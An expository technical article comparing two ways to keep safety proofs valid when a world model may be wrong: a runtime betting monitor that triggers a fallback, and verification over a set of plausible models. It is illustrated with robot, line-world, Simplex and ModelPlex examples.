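# Monitoring one world model and switching away, versus proving safety for every plausible world model

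## What a safety proof assumes about the world, and two ways to handle a wrong model

A safety proof for an autonomous system is a mathematical argument that the system will keep the probability of a specified harm below a set limit. Engineers want such proofs for flight controllers, robots and driving software, and some AI researchers want them for much more general systems. The proof holds only within a world model, which is a mathematical description, usually probabilistic, of how the environment responds to the system's actions.

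The designer therefore needs a plan in case the model is wrong. One plan, test-and-switch, is to prove safety for a single world model (the nominal model) and run a monitor that compares this model with incoming observations. When the two disagree, the monitor raises an alarm and a fallback, such as the brakes, a simpler controller or a person, takes over. The other plan, set-wide verification, is to keep a credal set, meaning all the models that the data have not yet ruled out, and permit only behaviour that is provably safe under all of them.

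### What a verifier proves

Suppose a robot must make 1,000 crossings. On any crossing it may slip, and a slip may end in a collision. The standard way to model this is a Markov decision process, or MDP. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines an MDP as a finite set of states with a starting state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. The definition also includes rewards, which aren't needed if the only question is safety. The robot's states could be "ready", "slipped", "across" and "collided", and its actions "cross" and "wait".

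A policy is the rule by which the system picks its actions. It may use the whole history and may randomise, but the simplest policies depend only on the current state. Once the designer fixes a policy, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left to make, so every event has a single probability. A safety property is a requirement on such events, for instance that no collision occurs in 1,000 crossings.

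To find the probability of harm, the verifier (the program or person doing the checking) works backwards from the end. With no steps left, the probability of harm is 1 in a harmful state and 0 in all others. With k + 1 steps left, a state s that is not itself harmful gets the value

h(k + 1, s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · h(k, s′)

where P is the transition function, π(s) is the action that the policy picks in s, and the sum runs over all next states s′. Harmful states keep the value 1 throughout. If the value at the starting state comes out no higher than some limit ε, the verifier can report that under model M, the probability of harm is at most ε.

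In the robot's nominal model, each crossing has a 0.05 probability of a slip, and a slip causes a collision with probability 0.001. The probability of a collision on a single crossing is therefore 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. Over 1,000 independent crossings, the probability of at least one collision is just under 0.049, so the robot would pass with ε set at 0.05. But nobody knows the true slip rate. The example assumes that the 0.001 figure is correct and only the slip rate is uncertain, which makes it simpler than most real cases.

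### Why the model is almost surely wrong

The guarantee applies only under model M. The sum uses M's transition function at every step. If the real floor follows other probabilities, the sum is still correct for M, but the true probability of harm may be lower than ε or far higher, and there is no way to tell which from the proof. If someone waxed the floor overnight, the verifier would produce the same certificate the next morning.

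A slightly wrong model should give a slightly wrong bound, but this only helps a designer who already knows how wrong the model can be. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) work through a very simple case. Suppose there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most δ per step, and that a policy provably meets its specification relative to the model over n steps. Then the policy should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this guarantee is 99 percent if δ is 0.00001, but only 37 percent if δ is 0.001. Because δ describes how the model relates to the world, proofs within the model cannot establish its value.

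A designer can't learn the exact model from data. Say an engineer watches 200 crossings and divides the number of slips by 200. The estimate can only be a multiple of 0.005, so it can't equal a true rate of 0.0437. Even if the true rate is exactly 0.05, the chance of seeing exactly ten slips is about 13 percent, and estimates anywhere between 0.02 and 0.08 would be unremarkable. More crossings narrow that range but never reduce it to a single value. Suilen and colleagues note that any method based on sampling carries a risk of statistical error, and that the requirement to know the transition probabilities exactly often can't be met in practice.

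Counting more slips also doesn't fix errors in the model's structure. An MDP assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If wet patches last for an hour, slips come in clusters, and a model with no state for "wet" stays wrong however much data it gets. The system may also change its own surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, so a good test record no longer applies. They advise assuming that such shifts will happen.

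### The two architectures side by side

| | Test-and-switch | Set-wide verification |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A nominal model, a safety property, a monitor with false-alarm level α, a fallback | A credal set with coverage error β, a safety property |
| Proof before deployment | Harm has probability at most ε under the nominal model | Harm has probability at most ε under every model in the set |
| Work at runtime | The monitor keeps score of how badly the observations fit the nominal model | None if the set stays fixed; otherwise the system updates the set and recomputes the worst case |
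| When the data disagree | The monitor raises an alarm and the fallback takes over | Models that the data contradict drop out, and the bound for the remaining ones still holds |

A designer who chooses test-and-switch proves the robot safe at a slip rate of 0.05, then runs it and counts its slips. If it slips too often, it stops or calls someone. A designer who chooses set-wide verification proves the safety bound for every slip rate in a range that fits the past data. That is easy here because the highest slip rate in the range is always the worst one. With more states and actions, finding the worst model takes substantial computation.

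Data that contradict the model are an emergency for test-and-switch, because its only safety proof depends on that model. Set-wide verification routinely drops models that the data contradict, which can help because a smaller set can have a milder worst case and so permit more behaviour. But if the data contradict every model in the set, none remains to verify against, and the architecture itself does not specify what to do next.

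Safety proofs use the worst plausible model because an average over the plausible models can understate the risk. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a committee of wise humans whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine of ten members predict no harm from some action, while the tenth predicts harm with probability 0.5. The average is 0.05, but if the tenth member is right, the true probability is ten times that. The highest prediction on the committee can never be lower than the correct member's prediction, so it is a safe upper bound on the probability of harm.

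The argument works only if the correct theory is among those considered. Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds require the true theory to have a nonzero prior probability. Test-and-switch does not require this, and can in principle catch a failure that nobody had thought of, provided that the failure shows up in the observations. However, between the moment the model goes wrong and the alarm, the robot continues to operate without a valid proof.

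### What α and β measure

The false-alarm level α and the coverage error β are both small probabilities that the designer picks in advance, and 0.01 would be an ordinary choice for either.

α is the largest allowed probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm although the nominal model is true. Picture 100 robots on floors where the slip rate really is 0.05. With α at 0.01, on average at most one of them will ever go to its fallback for no reason. This is a limit on waste. It carries no information about robots on floors with some other slip rate, and those are the robots in danger. A monitor with a cut cable never raises an alarm, so it has a perfect α of zero, and it protects nobody. It would be a mistake, then, to read an α of 0.01 as 99 percent confidence that the system is safe, or that a wrong model will come to light. When the model is wrong, safety depends on the detection time,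 which is the number of steps the monitor needs to raise the alarm, and on a fallback that works.

β is the largest allowed probability that the true world lies outside the credal set at any time the set is in use. Picture 100 robots again, each with its own set that the same procedure built from that robot's data. With β at 0.01, on average at most one of them relies on a set that at some point leaves out the truth. For that robot the proof does not apply, and its probability of harm could be anything. So β counts directly against safety, where α counts mainly against usefulness.

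Putting every conceivable model into the set also reduces β to zero, because the truth can then never fall outside it. But this is useless, because for almost any action the set will contain some model in which that action is a disaster, so the robot stays at the kerb. Bengio and colleagues report a milder form of this tension. Their bounds hold only with a certain probability, and raising that probability generally makes the bounds looser.

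### Where the two ideas come from

Switching comes from control engineering. The computer scientist Lui Sha published "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" in 2001, and *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. In the example, a slow sorting program has been proved correct and a fast one has not. The system runs the fast program against a timer, lets it reorder the list but not add, change or delete items, and then checks in a single pass whether the output is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever is used in place of the fast program, even if a person does the sorting.

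Steering a machine is harder, because there may be no way to check whether a given command is correct. Sha's Simplex architecture only checks whether the command would keep the machine within its stability margin, and rejects the command if it might not. In Sha's real-world example, the Boeing 777, the elaborate normal controller is supposed to stay within the stability envelope of a secondary controller, which is based on Boeing 747 control laws with more than 25 years of service. The same parts (a monitor, a backup controller and a switch) appear in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts Simplex as the runtime layer for machines with learned components, because design-time evidence cannot guarantee that such a machine will meet only situations its designers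 foresaw.

But Simplex is designed to guard against bad software, and its stability margin comes from a model of the machine. If a broken part changes how the machine moves, the margin may be wrong. Test-and-switch, as described here, keeps the switch but has the monitor check the world model instead of the controller's commands.

Credal sets come from the theory of imprecise probability, which represents uncertainty with a set of probability functions rather than the single function of standard theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the evidence only narrows the probability of drawing blue to a range from 0 to 2/3. The theory calls the ends of such a range the lower and upper envelopes,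 and set-wide verification bounds the upper envelope of harm.

The term "credal set" comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who has defended the approach since the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Levi held that refusing to give a single probability need not be a sign of confusion, since on some evidence any single number would be arbitrary. Levi also required the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. This requirement doesn't change a worst-case bound as long as the averages are of whole models, because the average of two harm probabilities cannot exceed the larger one. In his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, the statistician Peter Walley built a full statistical theory on such sets.

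The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues includes both ideas. Their guaranteed safe AI combines a world model, a safety specification that describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification relative to the model. The guarantee can rest on one world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them, and the formal appendix mentions credal sets. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sets for human behaviour in particular. Nobody has an accurate and readable model of a person, so the world model would list a range of possible behaviours, and the verifier would have to check the specification against each.

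They also want runtime monitoring. The designers' assumptions may hold only part of the time, so the relevant parts of the world model should be open to audit or monitoring while the system runs. If there are signs that the model is inaccurate, the operators' infrastructure would disable the AI system and hand control to a trustworthy backup. Simply switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous. In their driving example, the backup has its own narrower specification and its own world model, with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. If the backup's safety proof relied on the rejected model, that proof would no longer hold when the backup took over.

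One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that verification can take uncertainty about the model into account, and that every safety strategy rests on assumptions that might be false, which a world model at least makes explicit. This is a fair answer, but an explicit assumption can still be false. They also expect runtime monitoring to add safety, but they don't quantify how much, which depends on how quickly a monitor can detect a wrong model.

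## How a runtime test rejects a world model

A monitor has to keep the probability of a false alarm below α even if the system runs for years, and still detect a wrong model soon. Ordinary significance tests don't meet the first requirement, because their error bound holds only if the data are tested once.

### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

A significance test produces a p-value, the probability, if the model is correct, of data at least as extreme as those observed. Suppose an engineer watches the robot for 200 crossings, runs one test, and rejects the slip rate of 0.05 if the p-value is 0.05 or less. The engineer will reject a correct model at most 5 percent of the time. But a monitor that repeats the test after every crossing can raise a false alarm each time, and one false alarm is enough to trigger the fallback.

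The statistician Klim McPherson calculated the size of this effect for clinical trials in 1974. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, ten unadjusted looks at accumulating data raised a nominal 5 percent false-positive rate to nearly 20 percent in one scenario. Ten tests on separate data would have raised it to 40 percent, but successive looks share most of their data, so their false positives tend to coincide. A stricter threshold of 1.07 percent per look brought the overall rate back to 5 percent. Trial planners can set such a threshold because they know how many looks there will be, but a monitor keeps testing indefinitely.

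Cho and Sun (2026) address the unlimited case in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, which studies AI systems that revise an answer repeatedly and must decide when to release it. If a misleadingly small p-value has probability at least c(t) at every step t, whatever happened before, then the probability of a false alarm within T steps is at least 1 − exp(−(c(1) + … + c(T))). If every c(t) is 0.001, this bound is 63 percent after 1,000 steps and over 99 percent after 5,000. A designer could divide α among the steps, but the thresholds would have to shrink towards zero, so late in the run only extremely unusual data would raise an alarm.

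### Wealth, fair bets and Ville's inequality

The remedy is a running score that cannot be expected to grow while the model is right. Statisticians describe it as gambling against the model. The monitor stores a number called its wealth, which starts at 1. Before each observation it fixes a payoff e(x) ≥ 0 for every possible next state x, and afterwards it multiplies the wealth by the payoff for the state that occurred:

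W(t) = e₁(x₁) · e₂(x₂) · … · eₜ(xₜ)

A bet is fair if its expected payoff under the model is at most 1. The monitor may use everything observed so far to set the payoffs, but it must set them before it sees the next outcome.

Suppose the robot's designer suspects that a waxed floor would double the slip rate to 0.10. Dividing the suspected probabilities by the model's gives a payoff of 0.10/0.05 = 2 for a slip and 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947 for a clean crossing. Under the nominal model the expected payoff is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the bet is fair. Each slip doubles the wealth, and each clean crossing reduces it by about 5 percent. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, is based on the same ratio of probabilities.

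The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 100 when α is 0.01. Because every bet is fair, the expected wealth under the model is never above 1. If the wealth were 100 or more in over 1% of runs, those runs alone would push the average above 1, so the probability of this is at most 1%. This bound, known as Markov's inequality, applies only to a single moment chosen in advance.

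Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the same bound covers all moments together. To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting for good once its wealth reaches 100. Not betting is equivalent to a fair bet that pays 1 for every outcome, so the expected wealth after any number of steps is still at most 1. Every run that has raised an alarm by then has a wealth of at least 100, so such runs make up at most one in 100, whether the robot has made a thousand crossings or a million. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most α, and an engineer may check the wealth at any time without weakening the guarantee.

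Such a wealth process is called a test supermartingale. E-processes are a somewhat wider class, which matters when the hypothesis under test is a set of models. An e-process is a score that, for each model in the set, stays below some test supermartingale for that model, possibly a different one for each model. Ville's bound still applies. Some hypotheses can be tested only with this wider class, but Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, prove that the sets common in verification do not require it. If the plausible next-state distributions form a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, chosen separately for each history, then for every valid monitor there is a betting monitor that raises its alarm no later.

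### How long detection takes

A fair bet guarantees few false alarms and nothing else. A payoff of 1 for every outcome is perfectly fair and never raises an alarm. To find out how fast a better bet works, take logarithms, so that the product of payoffs becomes a sum. If the real world produces outcomes with distribution q, and the monitor repeats the same bet, then by the law of large numbers log W(t) comes close to t · g, where

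g = Σ q(x) · log e(x)

is the bet's growth rate. The alarm comes when log W(t) reaches log(1/α), so

detection time ≈ log(1/α) / g

provided that g is positive. On the waxed floor, the robot's bet has a growth rate of 0.10 × log 2 + 0.90 × log 0.947 ≈ 0.0207. With α at 0.01, the logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, and the alarm should come after about 223 crossings.

Detection time grows in proportion to log(1/α), so reducing α from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the false-alarm limit a hundred times stricter but only doubles the detection time. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) relies on this property for a policy that keeps testing one transition model while it acts.

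When the model is a single distribution p and the real distribution is q, the best bet pays q(x)/p(x). Its growth rate, which no other bet can exceed, is Σ q(x) · log(q(x)/p(x)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution and the model's. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (Sethi, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching limit for Markov chains. Any test that keeps its false alarm probability below α and is certain to detect the error at some point needs an average of at least log(1/α)/D steps, less a constant that doesn't depend on α. Here D is the divergence averaged over the states, weighted by how often the real system visits each one. Any test may therefore take very long to detect a large error in a state that the system seldom visits.

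### The windy line world

Kurečka and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a row of cells that tries to move left or right. In the model, the intended move succeeds with probability 0.75, and otherwise the agent slips to the opposite neighbour. To allow for estimation error, they test whether the probability lies between 0.65 and 0.85. In the real environment a wind blows to the right, so "right" succeeds with probability 0.95 and "left" with probability 0.55. Both values lie outside the interval, so the monitor should raise an alarm.

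Suppose the agent tries to move right, and a bet pays 1.1 if it succeeds and 0.4 if it slips. The bet has to be fair against infinitely many distributions, one for each success probability p in the interval. Its expected payoff is 1.1p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.7p, which rises with p, so its maximum in the interval is 0.995, at p = 0.85. Since the bet is fair there, it is fair everywhere in the interval. The same reasoning works with more than two outcomes, because an expected payoff is linear in the probabilities and so reaches its maximum at a corner of the set.

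At the true value of 0.95, the growth rate is 0.95 × log 1.1 + 0.05 × log 0.4 ≈ 0.045. With α = 0.05, the wealth must reach 20, which takes about 67 steps if the agent always moves right.

A greedier bet pays 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18 for a success and nothing for a slip. It is also fair, and its expected payoff under the wind is 1.12, higher than the modest bet's 1.065. But it is useless because the first slip, which comes after 20 steps on average, reduces the wealth to zero, and no later payoff can restore it. The growth rate therefore uses the average logarithm of the payoff rather than the average payoff.

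The best bet against an interval divides the true probabilities by those of the closest distribution inside it. For right moves, the payoffs are 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12 and 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33, and the detection time falls to about 59 steps. For left moves, the true probability is 0.55 and the closest value in the interval is 0.65, so the formula gives about 141 steps. The wind shifts the probability by 0.2 in both cases, but a shift near 0 or 1 is much easier to detect than one near the middle.

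### Monitors that must learn what to bet on

A deployed monitor doesn't have the true probabilities, so it has to learn from the data which bets are profitable. The main designs differ in how much they have to learn.

Transition-wise monitors estimate the next-state probabilities separately for every state. Fields, Javidi and Shekhar (2025), in *Sequential One-Sided Hypothesis Testing of Markov Chains*, test a single known chain this way. The payoff for each observed transition is its estimated probability divided by its probability under the model. Each estimate uses only earlier observations, so if the model is correct, the bet is fair even when the estimate is poor. With a suitable estimator, the log-wealth lost to learning grows only logarithmically with time, and for very small α the test is as fast as one given the true transition probabilities.

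Sethi and colleagues extend the approach to a whole set of chains. At each step they calculate how far the observed transition frequencies are from the closest chain in the set. Their test rejects the set when that distance exceeds log(1/α) plus a margin for estimation error. As α goes to zero, the detection time approaches their own lower limit. At ordinary values of α, however, the margin is much larger than log(1/α). For a chain with m states the margin is at least m(m − 1), which is 156 for 13 states, while log(1/α) is about 3 when α is 0.05.

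Score-based monitors instead reduce each prediction to one number. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025), where "alignment" means agreement between a model and reality, uses measures such as the Brier score. This is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. If the robot's model predicts a slip with probability 0.05, a clean crossing scores 0.005 and a slip scores 1.805. The expected score is 0.095 if the model is right and 0.185 if the true slip rate is 0.10.

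Henzinger and colleagues' monitor reports an interval for the model's average expected score so far, rather than accepting or rejecting the model. With a probability chosen in advance, every interval in the run is correct. They note that a single score may not be very informative on its own, so they also built a version that compares the model with a reference model. In their experiments, this version often identified the better predictor after a few hundred observations. Another version gives more weight to transitions that matter for the proof, such as an exit from a region that is safe and inescapable according to the model.

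Kurečka and colleagues turned the scores into fair bets to compare them with other monitors. They also propose their own monitor, the mixture of linear monitors. The designer describes each possible transition with a few features, such as its predicted probability and the position of the next cell. A parameter vector θ sets how strongly to bet on each feature. The same θ applies in every state, so evidence from different cells adds up. To learn θ, the monitor draws 300 parameter vectors at random, keeps a separate wealth for each, and raises the alarm when the average wealth reaches 1/α. An average of fair bets is fair, so Ville's bound still holds. The average is never less than 1/300 of the largest wealth, so the mixture's log-wealth is at most log 300 ≈ 5.7 below that of its best member.

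They compared the designs on a line of 13 cells, with α at 0.05 and an agent that chooses "left" 90 percent of the time.

| Monitor | What it has to learn | Average steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reference monitor, supplied with the true probabilities | Nothing | about 130 |
| Transition-wise | Separate probabilities in every cell | about 2,100 |
| Score-based | A few parameters, from predicted probabilities only | about 1,200 |
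| Mixture of linear monitors with coordinates | A few parameters, from predicted probabilities and positions | about 350 |

The transition-wise monitor in the table is the test of Fields and colleagues, adapted to intervals. It is slow because it must learn the wind separately in each cell, although the wind is the same everywhere. The score-based monitor learns faster, but its available bets are weaker, and even the best of them would need about 380 steps. The mixture does best here partly because its designer gave it the right features. Coordinates are an obvious choice when the error is a wind, but a designer who doesn't know what might go wrong can't choose features so well.

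Score-based bets can also miss an error entirely. Suppose the agent in the line world chooses each direction half the time, and the model gives every slip a probability of 0.25. Slips actually happen with probability 0.05 on right moves and 0.45 on left moves, which average to 0.25. The score depends only on the probability the model gave the outcome, not on the direction of the move, so the two errors cancel. The agent could walk for years without such a monitor gathering any evidence against the model. The same is true of a mixture monitor whose only features are predicted probabilities.

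The full experiment covered 925 cases in 23 environments. Eighteen of the environments were Markov chains from a standard benchmark collection. The researchers distorted the models of these chains in nine ways, for example by adding noise or swapping the largest and smallest probabilities of a state. The other five environments were grid worlds whose models left out the wind. Each case had 300 runs of 10,000 steps. In the 148 cases where the model was right, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below the 5 percent limit.

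For the 835 cases with altered models, Kurečka and colleagues counted 210,221 runs in which the reference monitor raised an alarm. The mixture monitor, here without coordinates, missed 5.0 percent of these, the score-based monitor 15.8 percent and the transition-wise monitor 21.5 percent. These shares make the monitors look somewhat better than they are, because they exclude about 23,000 runs with a wrong model, roughly a tenth of all such runs, in which even the reference monitor raised no alarm within 10,000 steps. That count omits 58 of the 835 cases, in which the real environment still lay within the model's intervals and raising no alarm was correct.

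Features mattered most in the grid worlds. The mixture monitor with coordinates detected nearly twice as many runs as the one without, 3.0 times as many as the score-based monitor and 5.6 times as many as the transition-wise one. Transition-wise monitors did well on small models and on models whose states the system revisits often, so they may be good enough for a robot that always crosses the same floor. A car that rarely meets the same situation twice needs to pool evidence across situations.

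### Estimating confidence in each assumption

An alarm from a betting monitor means that the model as a whole has failed a test. It doesn't identify which assumption of the safety proof has failed, or how likely the proof is to apply at that moment. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) proposes a graded alternative that addresses both.

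The method has three steps. First, engineers verify the system under explicit assumptions and write a logical formula that is sufficient for safety, such as "A₁ and A₂". They then build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that the assumption holds, and calibrate it on recorded data so that assumptions given a confidence of 0.8 hold about 80 percent of the time. Finally, they combine the estimates with a rule that suits the formula. For "A₁ and A₂", the natural rule is to multiply, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

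Multiplying the assumptions' probabilities gives the correct joint probability only if the assumptions are independent. With two assumptions this matters little. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the joint probability must be between 0.7 and 0.8. With ten assumptions at 0.9 each, the product is 0.35, but the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues prove their error bounds for two assumptions, under conditional independence. They also analyse a weighted average, but its bound on the calibration error is never below 0.5, which is too loose to be useful.

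They then show that the combined confidence has an average calibration error with respect to safety of at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. Here e₁ bounds how often behaviour that the model leaves out is safe anyway, e₂ bounds how often the system stays safe although an assumption fails, and e₃ is the error in estimating whether the assumptions hold. Only e₃ is needed to bound overconfidence. The proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold, so safety is at least as probable as the assumptions, and the monitor can overstate the probability of safety only as much as it overstates the probability that the assumptions hold.

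Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that must build up speed to climb a hill and on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Each had one monitor for whether the system was in the region covered by the proof and one for whether its motion fitted the model. They measured how well the monitors' confidences, separately and multiplied together, distinguished safe outcomes from unsafe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the car, the separate monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67, and the product scored 0.78. For the underwater vehicle, the separate monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66, and the product scored 0.82. The product estimated the probability of safety with an average error of 11 to 13 percentage points.

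Ruchkin and colleagues also tried to make the monitors more cautious by penalising overconfidence during calibration. This worked for the underwater vehicle, but for the car the worst overconfidence of the product stayed at about 18 percentage points. They suggest using such confidences as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety. That seems right, because calibration needs recorded data that resemble the situations the system will meet, and a wrong world model is often a sign that they don't. An operator who switches to the fallback whenever the confidence drops below 0.5 is also running a repeated test again, with no limit on false alarms over a long run.

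### Silent monitors and late changes

Since α limits only false alarms, a long run without an alarm does not confirm the model. Suppose the robot's true slip rate is 0.06 instead of 0.05. The probability of a collision in 1,000 crossings is then about 0.058, which exceeds the designer's limit of 0.05. The bet designed for a rate of 0.10 has a negative growth rate on this floor and less than a 10 percent chance of ever raising an alarm. Even the best possible bet would need about 4,600 crossings to raise one, and the robot makes only 1,000.

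Errors in the probabilities of rare events are even harder to detect. In the robot's model, a slip causes a collision with probability 0.001. If the true figure is 0.01, the probability of a collision in 1,000 crossings is 39 percent. Only slips provide evidence about this number, so even the best possible bet needs about 6,500 crossings to reject the model, and the robot will have had about three collisions by then. Henzinger and colleagues note that, without assumptions about the environment, a monitor can only measure how well the model has predicted so far.

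A runtime test can be slow to reject a model that is right at first and becomes wrong later. While the model is right, every fair bet except the constant payoff of 1 loses log-wealth on average. The robot's bet loses about 0.0167 per crossing on the normal floor, so after 1,000 crossings its log-wealth is typically around −16.7. If somebody then waxes the floor, the bet has to recover that loss before its wealth can approach 100, and the alarm takes about 1,030 crossings instead of 223. A monitor that learns its bets loses less, because its estimate approaches the model's value and its payoffs approach 1. But the earlier crossings then keep its estimate low after the floor changes. After 1,000 crossings with 50 slips and another 200 with 20, the estimated slip rate is still only 0.058.

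Restarting the test by resetting the monitor's wealth to 1 at regular intervals solves this, but α then limits the probability of a false alarm for each restart, not for the whole run. With α at 0.01, the limit for 100 restarts together is 63 percent. Kurečka and colleagues point to e-detectors, which combine test supermartingales to detect a change at an unknown time.

For a run of known length, a designer can also keep the original guarantee by splitting the starting wealth. Suppose the robot's monitor has ten accounts of 0.1 each and starts betting with a new one every 100 crossings. The total still starts at 1 and every bet is fair, so the probability of a false alarm stays below α. An account that opens just as the floor is waxed has to grow from 0.1 to 100, which takes about 334 crossings. In an unlimited run, later accounts would have to start with less and less, so the monitor would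 take longer to detect later changes.

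## What the switch to a fallback must guarantee

An alarm only switches control to the fallback, and by then it may be too late to prevent harm. A car two metres from a wall and moving at 20 metres per second will hit it, however good its brakes are. A safety argument for test-and-switch therefore has to cover the state the system is in when the alarm comes.

A state is recoverable if the fallback, starting from there, keeps the probability of harm below a set limit. Test-and-switch is sound only if the system is in a recoverable state whenever an alarm could come. Nobody knows in advance when the alarm will come, so in practice every state the system reaches before it has to be recoverable, including states the system reaches only because the nominal model is wrong.

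The robot example shows how easily a design can break this condition. The monitor's wealth doubles after a slip and shrinks after a clean crossing, so only a slip can push it to the alarm threshold. If the monitor updates immediately, every alarm comes just after a slip, while the robot is still crossing. Freezing would be safe at the kerb but dangerous mid-crossing, so a better fallback would finish the crossing and then refuse to start another.

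### Simplex and the recovery region

In Sha's Simplex architecture, decision logic chooses between a high-performance controller, which may be too complex to verify, and a simple, verified high-assurance controller. A state is admissible if it respects all of the machine's operating limits, such as a maximum engine speed. Foo lists three requirements for switching in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper. The decision logic must be able to take control from a faulty controller before the state becomes inadmissible, the high-assurance controller must be able to control the machine after the switch, and the state must then stay admissible and approach its target. The states that meet these requirements form the recovery region.

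The system must switch to the fallback by the edge of the recovery region, because waiting until the edge of the admissible states is too late. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. Ten metres from the wall, the car is still in an admissible state but outside the recovery region, because it can no longer stop in time. If the decision logic runs every 0.1 seconds, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the brakes must take over at the first check that finds it less than 27 metres away.

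For more complicated machines, engineers can find a recovery region with a Lyapunov function. This is a function of the state, similar to energy, that never increases while the assured controller is in charge, so a state that starts below a given level stays below it. In the method Foo describes, the states below a level form an ellipsoid, and engineers compute the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the operating limits. The decision logic switches to the assured controller when the state reaches the ellipsoid's surface. Foo adds that some processes, such as those in chemical plants, typically have no precise model, so engineers may have to determine the region by experiment.

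*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a barrier certificate to prove that the simple controller is safe, and automatically derives the switching conditions from it. According to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), Lyapunov functions are not easy to find for systems whose feedback control includes learned components. Simplex avoids much of this difficulty because it needs such a function only for the simple controller.

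### How ModelPlex turns a proof into a runtime check

Simplex does not check the model its recovery region comes from. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014) adds this check for hybrid systems, which combine discrete control decisions with continuous physics. Its running example is a water tank. Suppose the tank is 100 centimetres deep and its controller acts at least every 2 seconds. When the level is x centimetres, the controller may choose any flow between −1 and (100 − x)/2 centimetres per second. At a level of 90 centimetres, the largest permitted inflow is 5 centimetres per second, which would fill the tank in exactly 2 seconds.

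Before deployment, an engineer proves that under this model the tank never overflows, whatever permitted flows the controller chooses and however long it runs. The proof relies on an invariant, a property that is true at the start, remains true after every control cycle and implies safety.

At runtime, a model monitor checks whether at least one run of the model leads from each state to the next. If every pair of consecutive states passes, the whole history is a possible run of the model. The safety proof covers all possible runs, so the system is safe at the latest reading.

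This check involves differential equations and free choices, so it would be hard to carry out directly while the system runs. Mitsch and Platzer therefore give it to a theorem prover in advance. The prover simplifies the condition and proves what it can, which leaves an arithmetic formula about the old and new readings. For the tank, the flow must be within its permitted range, the elapsed time must be at most 2 seconds, and the new level must equal the old level plus flow times elapsed time. If the level was 90 and the flow was 3 for 2 seconds, the new level must be 96. A reading of 97 contradicts the model and immediately triggers the alarm. The formula has 32 operators for the tank, 1,111 for a cruise control system and 19,850 for a speed-limit system, but evaluating it still takes only arithmetic.

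A second monitor checks the controller's commands, much as Simplex does, so the fallback can replace a bad command before it has any effect. The fallback can't prevent a physical deviation from the model in this way, because the model monitor detects the deviation only after it has happened. Suppose the pump delivers 10 percent more than the controller asks for. With the level at 90 and an inflow of 5, the water reaches the top of the tank before the 2 seconds are over, so the alarm comes after the overflow has begun.

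Mitsch and Platzer's solution is a prediction monitor. It uses a second model, with a stated tolerance around the physics, to compute the worst result a command could have before the next check. With a tolerance of 10 percent, it rejects any inflow above 10/(2 × 1.1) ≈ 4.55, so the faulty pump can no longer cause an overflow within one cycle. When the system deviates from the original model, it is still safe if the monitor approved the previous command and the deviation was within the tolerance. If reality can be arbitrarily far from the model, no guarantee is possible, and the fallback can only try to limit the damage.

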